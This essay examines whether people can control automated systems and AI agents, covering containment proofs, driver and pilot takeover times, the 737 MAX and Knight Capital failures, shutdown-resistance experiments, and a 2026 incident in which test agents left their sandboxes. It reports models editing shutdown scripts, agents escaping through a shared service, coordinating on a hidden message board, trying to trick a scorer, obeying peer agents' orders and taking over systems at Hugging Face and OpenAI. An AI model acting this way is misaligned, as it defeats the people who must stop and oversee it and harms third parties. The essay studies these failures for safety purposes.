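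Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety, but not both. People who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, and people who hand it over depend on the machine's judgement. In his view, merging the person with the machine would not help for long, because the human part would become the bottleneck.

Engineers avoid part of this dilemma by using different kinds of control at different control points. A self-driving car could pull over safely in response to a spoken request and also have a switch that cuts the power immediately. SAE International already lets a level 4 car delay handing over the driving, which is implicit control. The warehouse uses explicit control for its red button and accepts that someone may occasionally stop a cart in front of a fire door, because the supervisor can push the cart away.

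Yampolskiy would answer that a superintelligence may allow no second attempt, so partial safety is not enough. In the paper, he deliberately considers the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. He accepts that a fixed noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable and leaves the cases in between for future work. Today's agents are among those cases, so a company cannot use the paper's conclusion to judge whether it can control the agent it is about to deploy.

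The paper also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that people call something impossible when they have a proof from stated assumptions, but also when they merely can't see how to do it. A claim that no design could ever work needs a proof. Most of the statements Yampolskiy collects on both sides are opinions. One supposed theorem among them is that safety can't be guaranteed worldwide, because somebody could copy a safe AI, remove its safeguards and distribute the result. That is a problem for governments, but it doesn't show that the original AI was uncontrollable.

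### Reducing containment to the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offers a proof, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. The proof builds on the *halting problem*, the task of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had such a program, called Halt. They could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Halt on Contrary's own code, then runs forever if the result is "it stops" and stops if the result is "it runs forever". Halt is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

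Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a procedure that blocks a program if it would harm people and allows it otherwise. This needs a way of predicting harm, a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that is true if program *R* harms people when it receives the input *D*. They show in four steps that no such function can work for every program:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* without any contact with the outside world, and then does something harmful.
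3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops, so Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is true if and only if *T* stops on *I*.
4. Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

For a cart, *T* could be a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and the harmful step could be driving into the shelving. To predict whether the cart will ever crash, a checker has to work out whether such a number exists. The same construction works for any question that a search could answer.

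Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. They add that we might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent, because by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

### What engineers can still check

The proof shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program, but many individual programs are easy to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them, and when the paper appeared, about 40 five-state programs were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, but the problem is still unsolved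 for larger programs.

Engineers can also settle for a checker that sometimes reaches no verdict. For example, it could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, and block the program if it finds none. If its proofs are sound, it never lets a harmful program through, but it blocks some harmless ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Alfonseca and colleagues require containment to allow every harmless program. Schneider's monitors also block some harmless behavior when they enforce a stricter rule than the one people care about. Computability theory does not determine how much useful work such a checker blocks.

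Limiting the running time helps too. If a timer cuts the power after ten minutes, a checker can run HaltHarm for ten minutes in a simulation and see whether it reaches the harmful step. Finite memory alone helps little. A program with no outside input and 100 bits of memory must stop or repeat itself within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but a checker running a billion steps per second could need 40 trillion years to reach that point. The simulation must also receive the same input as the real machine, which is easy to arrange for HaltHarm but hard for cart B, because cart B responds to people and pallets that nobody can list in advance.

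Restricting the machine's actions avoids this difficulty. Cart B's scanner and brakes don't rely on predicting the planner, so they would work even if the planner were running HaltHarm. The proof assumes that the program can carry out its harmful step, which the cart's hardware prevents. Alfonseca and colleagues repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a narrow channel of communication with a superintelligence might be dangerous, while complete isolation would make the machine useless. That argument concerns persuasion and cunning, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

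Another option is to write a program together with a proof that it is safe. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices and programs this way, with methods other than AI used to check the proofs. The checker then only has to follow an existing proof, rather than analyse an arbitrary program. Sha's sorting example similarly relies on an answer being easier to check than to produce.

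Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that it could work for a superintelligence, which would use an unrestricted programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The language is the weakest of these reasons, since engineers already verify particular programs in languages that can express any computation. The state of the world is a much stronger reason, because a proof about cart B holds only if its model of the floor, the brakes and the people is accurate. *AI and World Models* concedes that every such proof depends on a world model. The proof also needs an exact definition of harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. Nobody has such a definition, and that may well be a bigger obstacle than the halting problem.

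These methods work best while people decide which programs may run. If an agent writes a new program for each task, someone has to check every program or confine them all, which may slow the agent down. An agent that can run anything it writes, without checks or confinement, comes close to meeting the theorem's assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues say nobody should build that kind of agent.

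## Whether people can take over from fixed automation in time

The case for avoiding agents depends on people being able to control the machines that remain. Anyone can see where Cart A's line leads, but knowing what a machine normally does helps only if someone can step in when it does something else. In the 2010s, an aircraft's trim software and a stockbroker's order router led to disasters by following fixed rules, while people who had the means to stop them struggled to work out what was wrong.

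### The time budget

A person can take over in time only if

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

where *T* is the time until nobody can prevent the harm any more. This moment often comes well before the harm itself.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. Its sensors detect a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead, which the software can't handle, so the car sounds an alarm. It would hit the lorry in 8 seconds. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 25²/(2 × 5) = 62.5 metres, so the driver has to start braking within

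T = (200 − 62.5)/25 = 5.5 seconds

In that time the driver has to look up from a phone, understand the situation and put a foot on the pedal. If the sensors miss the lorry, no alarm sounds, and the outcome depends on whether the driver was watching the road.

The formula has no term for how the machine selects its actions. A fixed design can shorten the first two terms, because people can learn what to expect from it, but it does not lengthen *T*.

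### People who only watch

Automation also tends to make people slower to notice, decide and act. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in process plants and on flight decks. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, including taking over when the automation fails.

Operators can miss faults because even highly motivated people can't spend more than about half an hour watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If one of cart A's wheels slowly wears down, the steering compensates a little more each day, and the cart stays on its line until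 the steering reaches its limit.

Operators who take over from automation make worse decisions because they lack a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. An operator who has to take over immediately must decide with very little information.

Operators get worse at controlling a process manually because unused skills fade. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After months of only watching the automation, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, even though a breakdown usually requires more skill than normal running.

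Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

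Experiments broadly support this account. A 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in their reply to Kaber, combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the machine did more of a given function or took over later functions, such as selecting an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment, the researchers calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and each measure of performance.

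| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better routine work and worse recovery. The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also select the action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. But judging by the individual results, only two of those six experiments measured recovery, so the second figure could easily change with more data.

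Most of the participants were students doing simulated tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such evidence applies to complex workplaces. The direction of the effect is still believable because it fits what Bainbridge saw in industry.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sits in a driving simulator, often doing a task such as reading, while the car drives itself. Then an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers time how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button.

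The 520 average times from these studies had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, the latter in an experiment where drivers had a 60-second countdown. Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device instead of having both hands free | +1.33 s |
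| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something hands-free instead of having no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alarm with sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The rows for closed eyes and for sound are each based on five or fewer studies. Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time, probably because they used it to check their mirrors and settle into position. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors, rather than aim only for faster takeovers.

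The average response time of 2.72 seconds is well under the 5.5 seconds available, but the drivers who crash are usually slower than average. Suppose response times in the example average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds between drivers, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 5 per cent of drivers would then start braking too late. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the car would have to give drivers 7.9 seconds, so its sensors would have to detect the lorry from 260 metres instead of 200. This assumes that drivers don't respond more slowly when they have more time.

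Real drivers may well do worse than the study participants. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know they can't get hurt. The averages leave out participants who never reacted. Most participants took part in several trials, which makes people faster. The measured time also ends at the first touch of the controls, and some studies found that people in a hurry braked or steered dangerously hard. For such reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget. One earlier review they cite considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

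### Controllability classes for cars

Car engineers build estimates like these into their safety ratings. Under the ISO 26262 standard, they list the hazardous events that a fault could cause and put each in one of four controllability classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | The radio suddenly gets louder |
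| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | The seat moves while the car is being driven |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% | Anti-lock braking fails in an emergency stop |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | The brakes fail |

The car in the example would be in class C2, since about 95 per cent of drivers brake in time. With a sensor range of 260 metres it would just reach C1.

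The engineers also rate how severe the injuries could be, from S0 to S3, and how often the driving situation occurs, from E0 to E4. Together the three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. For a fault that could kill someone (S3) in an everyday situation (E4), C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. Engineers who are more optimistic about drivers' ability to control a fault therefore have to do less work on the machine.

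Evidence for the controllability class can come from tests with drivers, experience with similar cars or expert judgement. The standard treats 20 tests in which every driver succeeds as adequate support for C2. This result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 86 per cent of drivers would cope. Showing 99 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 drivers with no failures, so C1 ratings rest mostly on judgement. Engineers may also assume that the driver has a licence, obeys the law and is fit to drive. These assumptions are reasonable for someone driving an ordinary car, but much less so for someone who has spent an hour watching films while the car drove itself.

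### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains how it affected the design of the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

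MCAS followed a short rule that pushed the nose down if the autopilot was off, the flaps were in and one sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they let go of the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. A repair firm had miscalibrated the left sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and altitude. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected this,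 but about five seconds later it happened again. They then extended the flaps, which stops MCAS from operating, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered every push, but the last few only partly. All 189 people on board died.

A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the tail. He turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. The switches were therefore a working control point, but the crew needed several minutes and the help of a third pilot in the cockpit to find it, according to ThePrint.

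After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to use the cutout switches in such a case and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, the crew discussed the switches and then apparently used them. This also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. The tail was still tilted, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. The engines remained at take-off thrust, and the nose-down force became harder and finally impossible to oppose, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots, which suggests that the motor was on again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed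 the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

Boeing, following FAA guidance, assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it at once. Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, examined this assumption in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Boeing allowed three seconds for the first response, but both Lion Air crews took about eight, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The assumption also applied to crews who did not know that MCAS existed.

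The extra five seconds were probably not the main problem, since the Lion Air pilots countered MCAS many times. They had much more trouble working out which of several alarms mattered. Boeing's simulator tests could not reveal this. The engineers moved the tail directly without simulating the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had no shaking column or conflicting displays. Based on these tests, Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries lighter requirements. The controllability classes for cars similarly reduce the requirements on a system when drivers are expected to handle its failures.

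Several measures could have broken this chain. The cheapest was to check the sensor after fitting it, which the mechanics were supposed to do anyway. Software could also have compared the aircraft's two existing sensors and switched MCAS off whenever they disagreed. The pilots would then have lost its help with handling, a small loss compared with what happened. Boeing's revised version does this, and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Testing a failed sensor in the simulator would have taken some extra sessions, though the results might have forced Boeing into a redesign or costly pilot training. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would have been the most expensive option for the airlines. The FAA issued a directive after that crash and prohibited flights only after the second (FAA, 2021).

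The NTSB also recommended displays that show pilots the most urgent action when many alarms sound at once. Such displays would shorten the time pilots need to decide, but someone has to design and certify them for each aircraft.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital had far more time to notice its problem than the pilots did. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock-market regulator, traces the failure back nine years. Knight's order router split customers' large orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

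In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and no second person checked the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not send that information to the router.

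In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades totalling 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent. The firm lost over $460 million.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average rate that morning, Knight would have passed this limit in less than a second, so no person could have enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alarm or connect to anything that could stop orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where each one came from.

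Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. These still held the old code too, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Ashby's law suggests why the technicians should have disconnected the router before looking for the cause. To repair it, they had to find out which of many possible faults it had, but they could have disconnected it as soon as they knew something was badly wrong. If the losses had grown evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

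| When | What could have broken the chain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Deleting the unused code | Some programming time |
| 2005 | Testing Power Peg after moving its counter | One test |
| July 2012 | A second technician checking all eight servers | Probably less than a day's work |
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Treating the e-mails as alerts | Staff time, including for false alarms |
| From 9:30 | An automatic limit that halts the router | Delays to genuine orders when it trips wrongly |
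| From 9:30 | A rule for disconnecting the router by hand | The same delays, and losses until someone acts |

The SEC thought that the second technician's check, the test and better use of the e-mails could each have prevented the losses. The automatic limit would have been the most dependable safeguard, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the fault. A mistaken stop would have hurt customers, since the router handled about 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. But Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system without checking whether other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million settlement.

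### What choice would have added

Neither MCAS nor Power Peg would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent. MCAS would have kept sending the same command even if a mechanic had reversed the motor so that the command raised the nose. Power Peg sent orders whether or not anyone still wanted the shares. So they were hard to stop because of speed, opacity (people couldn't see what the machine was doing or why) and coupling (a fault in one part quickly affected others), not because the machine was choosing among actions.

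Opacity probably did the most damage. Knight had 89 minutes of warnings before the market opened, and the Lion Air pilots kept their aircraft flying for several minutes after MCAS first activated. Faster automation would have made both cases worse, but people had time to reach a switch that would have worked had they known to use it. Coupling made the faults harder to recognise. One bad sensor set off MCAS, the shaking control column and the conflicting displays together, and Knight's attempted repair spread the fault from one server to eight.

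AI agents share all three problems: they can act faster than anyone can read their logs, nobody fully understands their neural networks, and they often have access to many other systems. Agents therefore need the safeguards that would have worked here just as much, such as limits that take effect automatically and tests with realistic failures.

A system's ability to choose its actions could sometimes help. A router that selected its orders by their expected results might have stopped buying once the customers had their shares. But MCAS had only one way to move the tail, so the danger from it ended when the earlier Lion Air crew disconnected the motor. An agent trying to bring the nose down might have looked for another way, and the pilots would then have had to notice, decide and act again.

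## Whether today's AI agents stop when told to

A software agent may keep running after people want it to stop because it resists the stop, works around an obstacle, or receives the stop late. Cart B would be resisting if it disabled its own red button. It would be working around an obstacle if staff closed aisle 4 and it took aisle 5 instead, since nobody had told it to stop. The stop would be late if the supervisor was on the phone and nobody pressed the working button as the cart drove into the dock.

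These failures need different remedies. Engineers can deal with resistance by training the agent differently or moving the switch out of its reach. They can prevent workarounds only by blocking every route to the aim or making clear that the aim itself is off limits. Preventing late stops requires better alarms, clearer rules about who decides, and faster equipment. Researchers have mostly looked for resistance in laboratory tests, but an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 consisted almost entirely of workarounds and late stops.

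### Palisade's shutdown tests

In May 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported the best-known case of an AI model resisting shutdown. It gave several commercial models a series of maths problems, and o3, then OpenAI's newest model, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, according to Macao News' *ChatGPT’s latest model refused an order to shut itself down* (2025).

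Each model could run commands on a computer and fetched the problems one at a time. After the third, it received a warning that asking for another would start a script that shut the computer down. The model could accept this and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or first edit the script so that it did nothing. o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, so it wasn't disobeying one. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. At that rate, someone who had to stop the agent 20 times would have a 77 per cent chance (1 − 0.93²⁰) of at least one failure.

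Later that year, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, by Palisade researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), reported similar behaviour in Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models sabotaged the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time. The rate depended on the wording of the prompt, including how clearly it told the model to allow the shutdown and how strongly it evoked self-preservation.

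Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that conflicting instructions explained much of this. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, without saying which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in their tests.

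Palisade's published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, answers part of this objection with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Stronger and clearer instructions changed how often models interfered with shutdown, which is consistent with the objection. But models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority, so if models resisted only because they could not tell which instruction ranked higher, putting the shutdown instruction in the system prompt should have made them more obedient.

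Even where ambiguity explains the resistance, operators still have a problem. A stop order almost always conflicts with an unfinished task, and few people in an emergency will add that stopping takes priority. Developers would have to set that priority in advance, through training or standing instructions, and the system prompt results suggest that standing instructions alone are unreliable.

ScienceAlert reports that Palisade's engineers attribute the resistance to a drive to complete the assigned task rather than to a survival drive. That matches Omohundro's chess robot, which avoids being unplugged only because it can't play chess afterwards. But wording that evokes self-preservation also affects the resistance, which suggests that unfinished tasks may not fully explain it.

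Palisade's script was also an unusually weak switch, because the model could edit it. If the company running the model cut off its computing power, editing the script would not keep it running. The tests therefore show that some models tamper with a shutdown control they can reach, not that people are unable to stop them. The models Palisade names date from 2025, so their tampering rates are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026. In 2026 tests by Cullen and colleagues, newer but much smaller models still gave up part of their score to influence a shutdown, though only in hypothetical written choices.

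### Stopping or refusing?

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested a much wider range of situations. They argue that training a model to behave well does not guarantee that people can halt, override or redirect it once it is running, and that developers should test this separately. Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six risk categories. Each task combines a goal, a safety or control condition, a behaviour the condition rules out, and a criterion for judging the result.

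Li and colleagues gave the tasks to agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A run counts as a failure if the agent continues on the forbidden course despite the condition. They then repeated the test with two kinds of safeguard added as *skills*, or add-on packages for the agent. SafeSkills came from a public collection of safety-oriented skills, while AutoSkills used an automated system to select skills and mediate the agent's actions.

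| Tasks | Failure rate with no added safeguards | With SafeSkills | With AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Keeping unauthorised access to a system | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The better of the two safeguards therefore prevented a net of about 45 failures in 900 tasks. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and added a warning, but still completed some useful part of the forbidden task. Li and colleagues conclude that agents treat control signals as preferences expressed in conversation rather than as binding orders.

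However, the figure of 0.63 probably does not measure whether agents stop when told to. Li and colleagues generated the tasks with methods for *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training), and people then reviewed and revised them. They count giving "actionable assistance" with the forbidden goal as a failure. A model can therefore fail by answering a harmful question when nobody has tried to interrupt it, and it can pass by refusing at the start, which does not show whether it would stop halfway through a job.

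The control condition is also part of the task description, so the agent reads the restriction together with the goal it conflicts with. This is closer to the conflicting instructions in Palisade's tests than to someone pressing a stop button. The categories group tasks by kind of harm, so the rates do not show how often agents ignored a stop signal. None of the three set-ups included a way to halt the agent without its cooperation, which Li and colleagues propose as the next step.

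ControlBench provides better evidence about written rules than about stopping. An operator who relies on telling an agent what not to do can expect little extra protection from installing a safety skill. To measure stopping directly, researchers could give agents a harmless job such as sorting files, send a stop order at a random point, and count the actions each agent takes afterwards. Agents would have no reason to refuse such a job, so researchers would not mistake a refusal for a successful stop.

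During a long task, an agent may also lose track of a limit it accepted earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained the model to retain them better. When it restored limited access, it added an external monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue, even if the agent has lost track of all its instructions.

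### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to retrieve a hidden code by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software. Agents misused this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

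The technical report that OpenAI published in August dates most of the main interventions, several of them to the minute. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What people did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The managers who handled the July outage did not learn how much this mattered |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that it need not stop | Agents kept misusing the shared service for another week |
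| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | The repair closed the known route to administrator access and erased the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests | Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out | Agents turned to OpenAI's own network |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Agents gained control of a research cluster while staff investigated |
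| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff began stopping the runs | OpenAI had blocked all new runs by 20 July |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the whole family of models | Staff found and shut down one more version on 29 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early entries as missed warnings. In the most striking one, on 27 June, the responders had found the right test and knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the advice was to let the run continue. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. As with the 97 e-mails at Knight Capital, the information had reached the company but not the people who needed it.

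The repair on 5 and 6 July targeted one route rather than the agents. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later. Erasing the messages also left the models unchanged. The model mainly responsible had gone through training while agents had an unauthorised message board, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced this kind of communication. The agents soon set up another message board.

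In the formula for taking over in time, t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act), most of the delay was in t(notice). The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and the alert came 276 hours later, on 19 July. Staff then took 5 hours and 34 minutes, 2 per cent of the total, to start stopping the runs. Even in that short time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account. One of them solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the first stop.

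After the runs were stopped, responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six of the agents' programs, which they did on 20 July. Some of the trouble on 19 July had arisen because agents running on a different model found material left from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access. In such a case, ending every run of the first model would not have been enough, because agents running on the next model could still use what the first had left behind.

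### What the agents did when something blocked them

The research group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on about 1,300 transcripts, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

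Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. The agents also misjudged the scorer, which did not check for the kind of cheating they were trying to hide, so the attack gained them nothing.

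This looks much more like working around obstacles than resisting a stop. The agents knew they were exceeding their task; one wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. But the missing internet connection and the closed route were not orders to stop, and the agents looked for ways past them as they would have with any other fault.

Their reactions on 13 July support this reading. When Hugging Face cut them off as a defence, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another considered replacing an expired credential, then also waited. An operator who wants agents to give up an aim may therefore have to tell them to give it up as well as block them.

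METR also found agents that ended or endangered their own runs to help the group. Agents with little of their computing budget left volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing. One with a very large budget left also agreed, reasoning that its prospects were already poor ("Sacrifice rational"). These agents did not put staying switched on above everything else, which is evidence against a general survival drive, but it does not show that they would have accepted a stop that defeated the group's aim.

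Nobody told the agents to stop during the period METR studied. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but could not find out why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards. The most effective interruption of the attack before Hugging Face responded may therefore have been an accident, and it did not require the agents' cooperation.

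Agents also gave each other orders, and often obeyed them. They developed signals such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with each other's work. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems looked unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Nobody had authorised the second agent, so it was not a controller in ISO/IEC's terms. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

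Some agents recognised the activity as hacking and declined to take part. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it tested them with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product. Instructions to stay within bounds can evidently greatly reduce this behaviour, but if the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. One successful agent was enough to show hundreds of others how to proceed.

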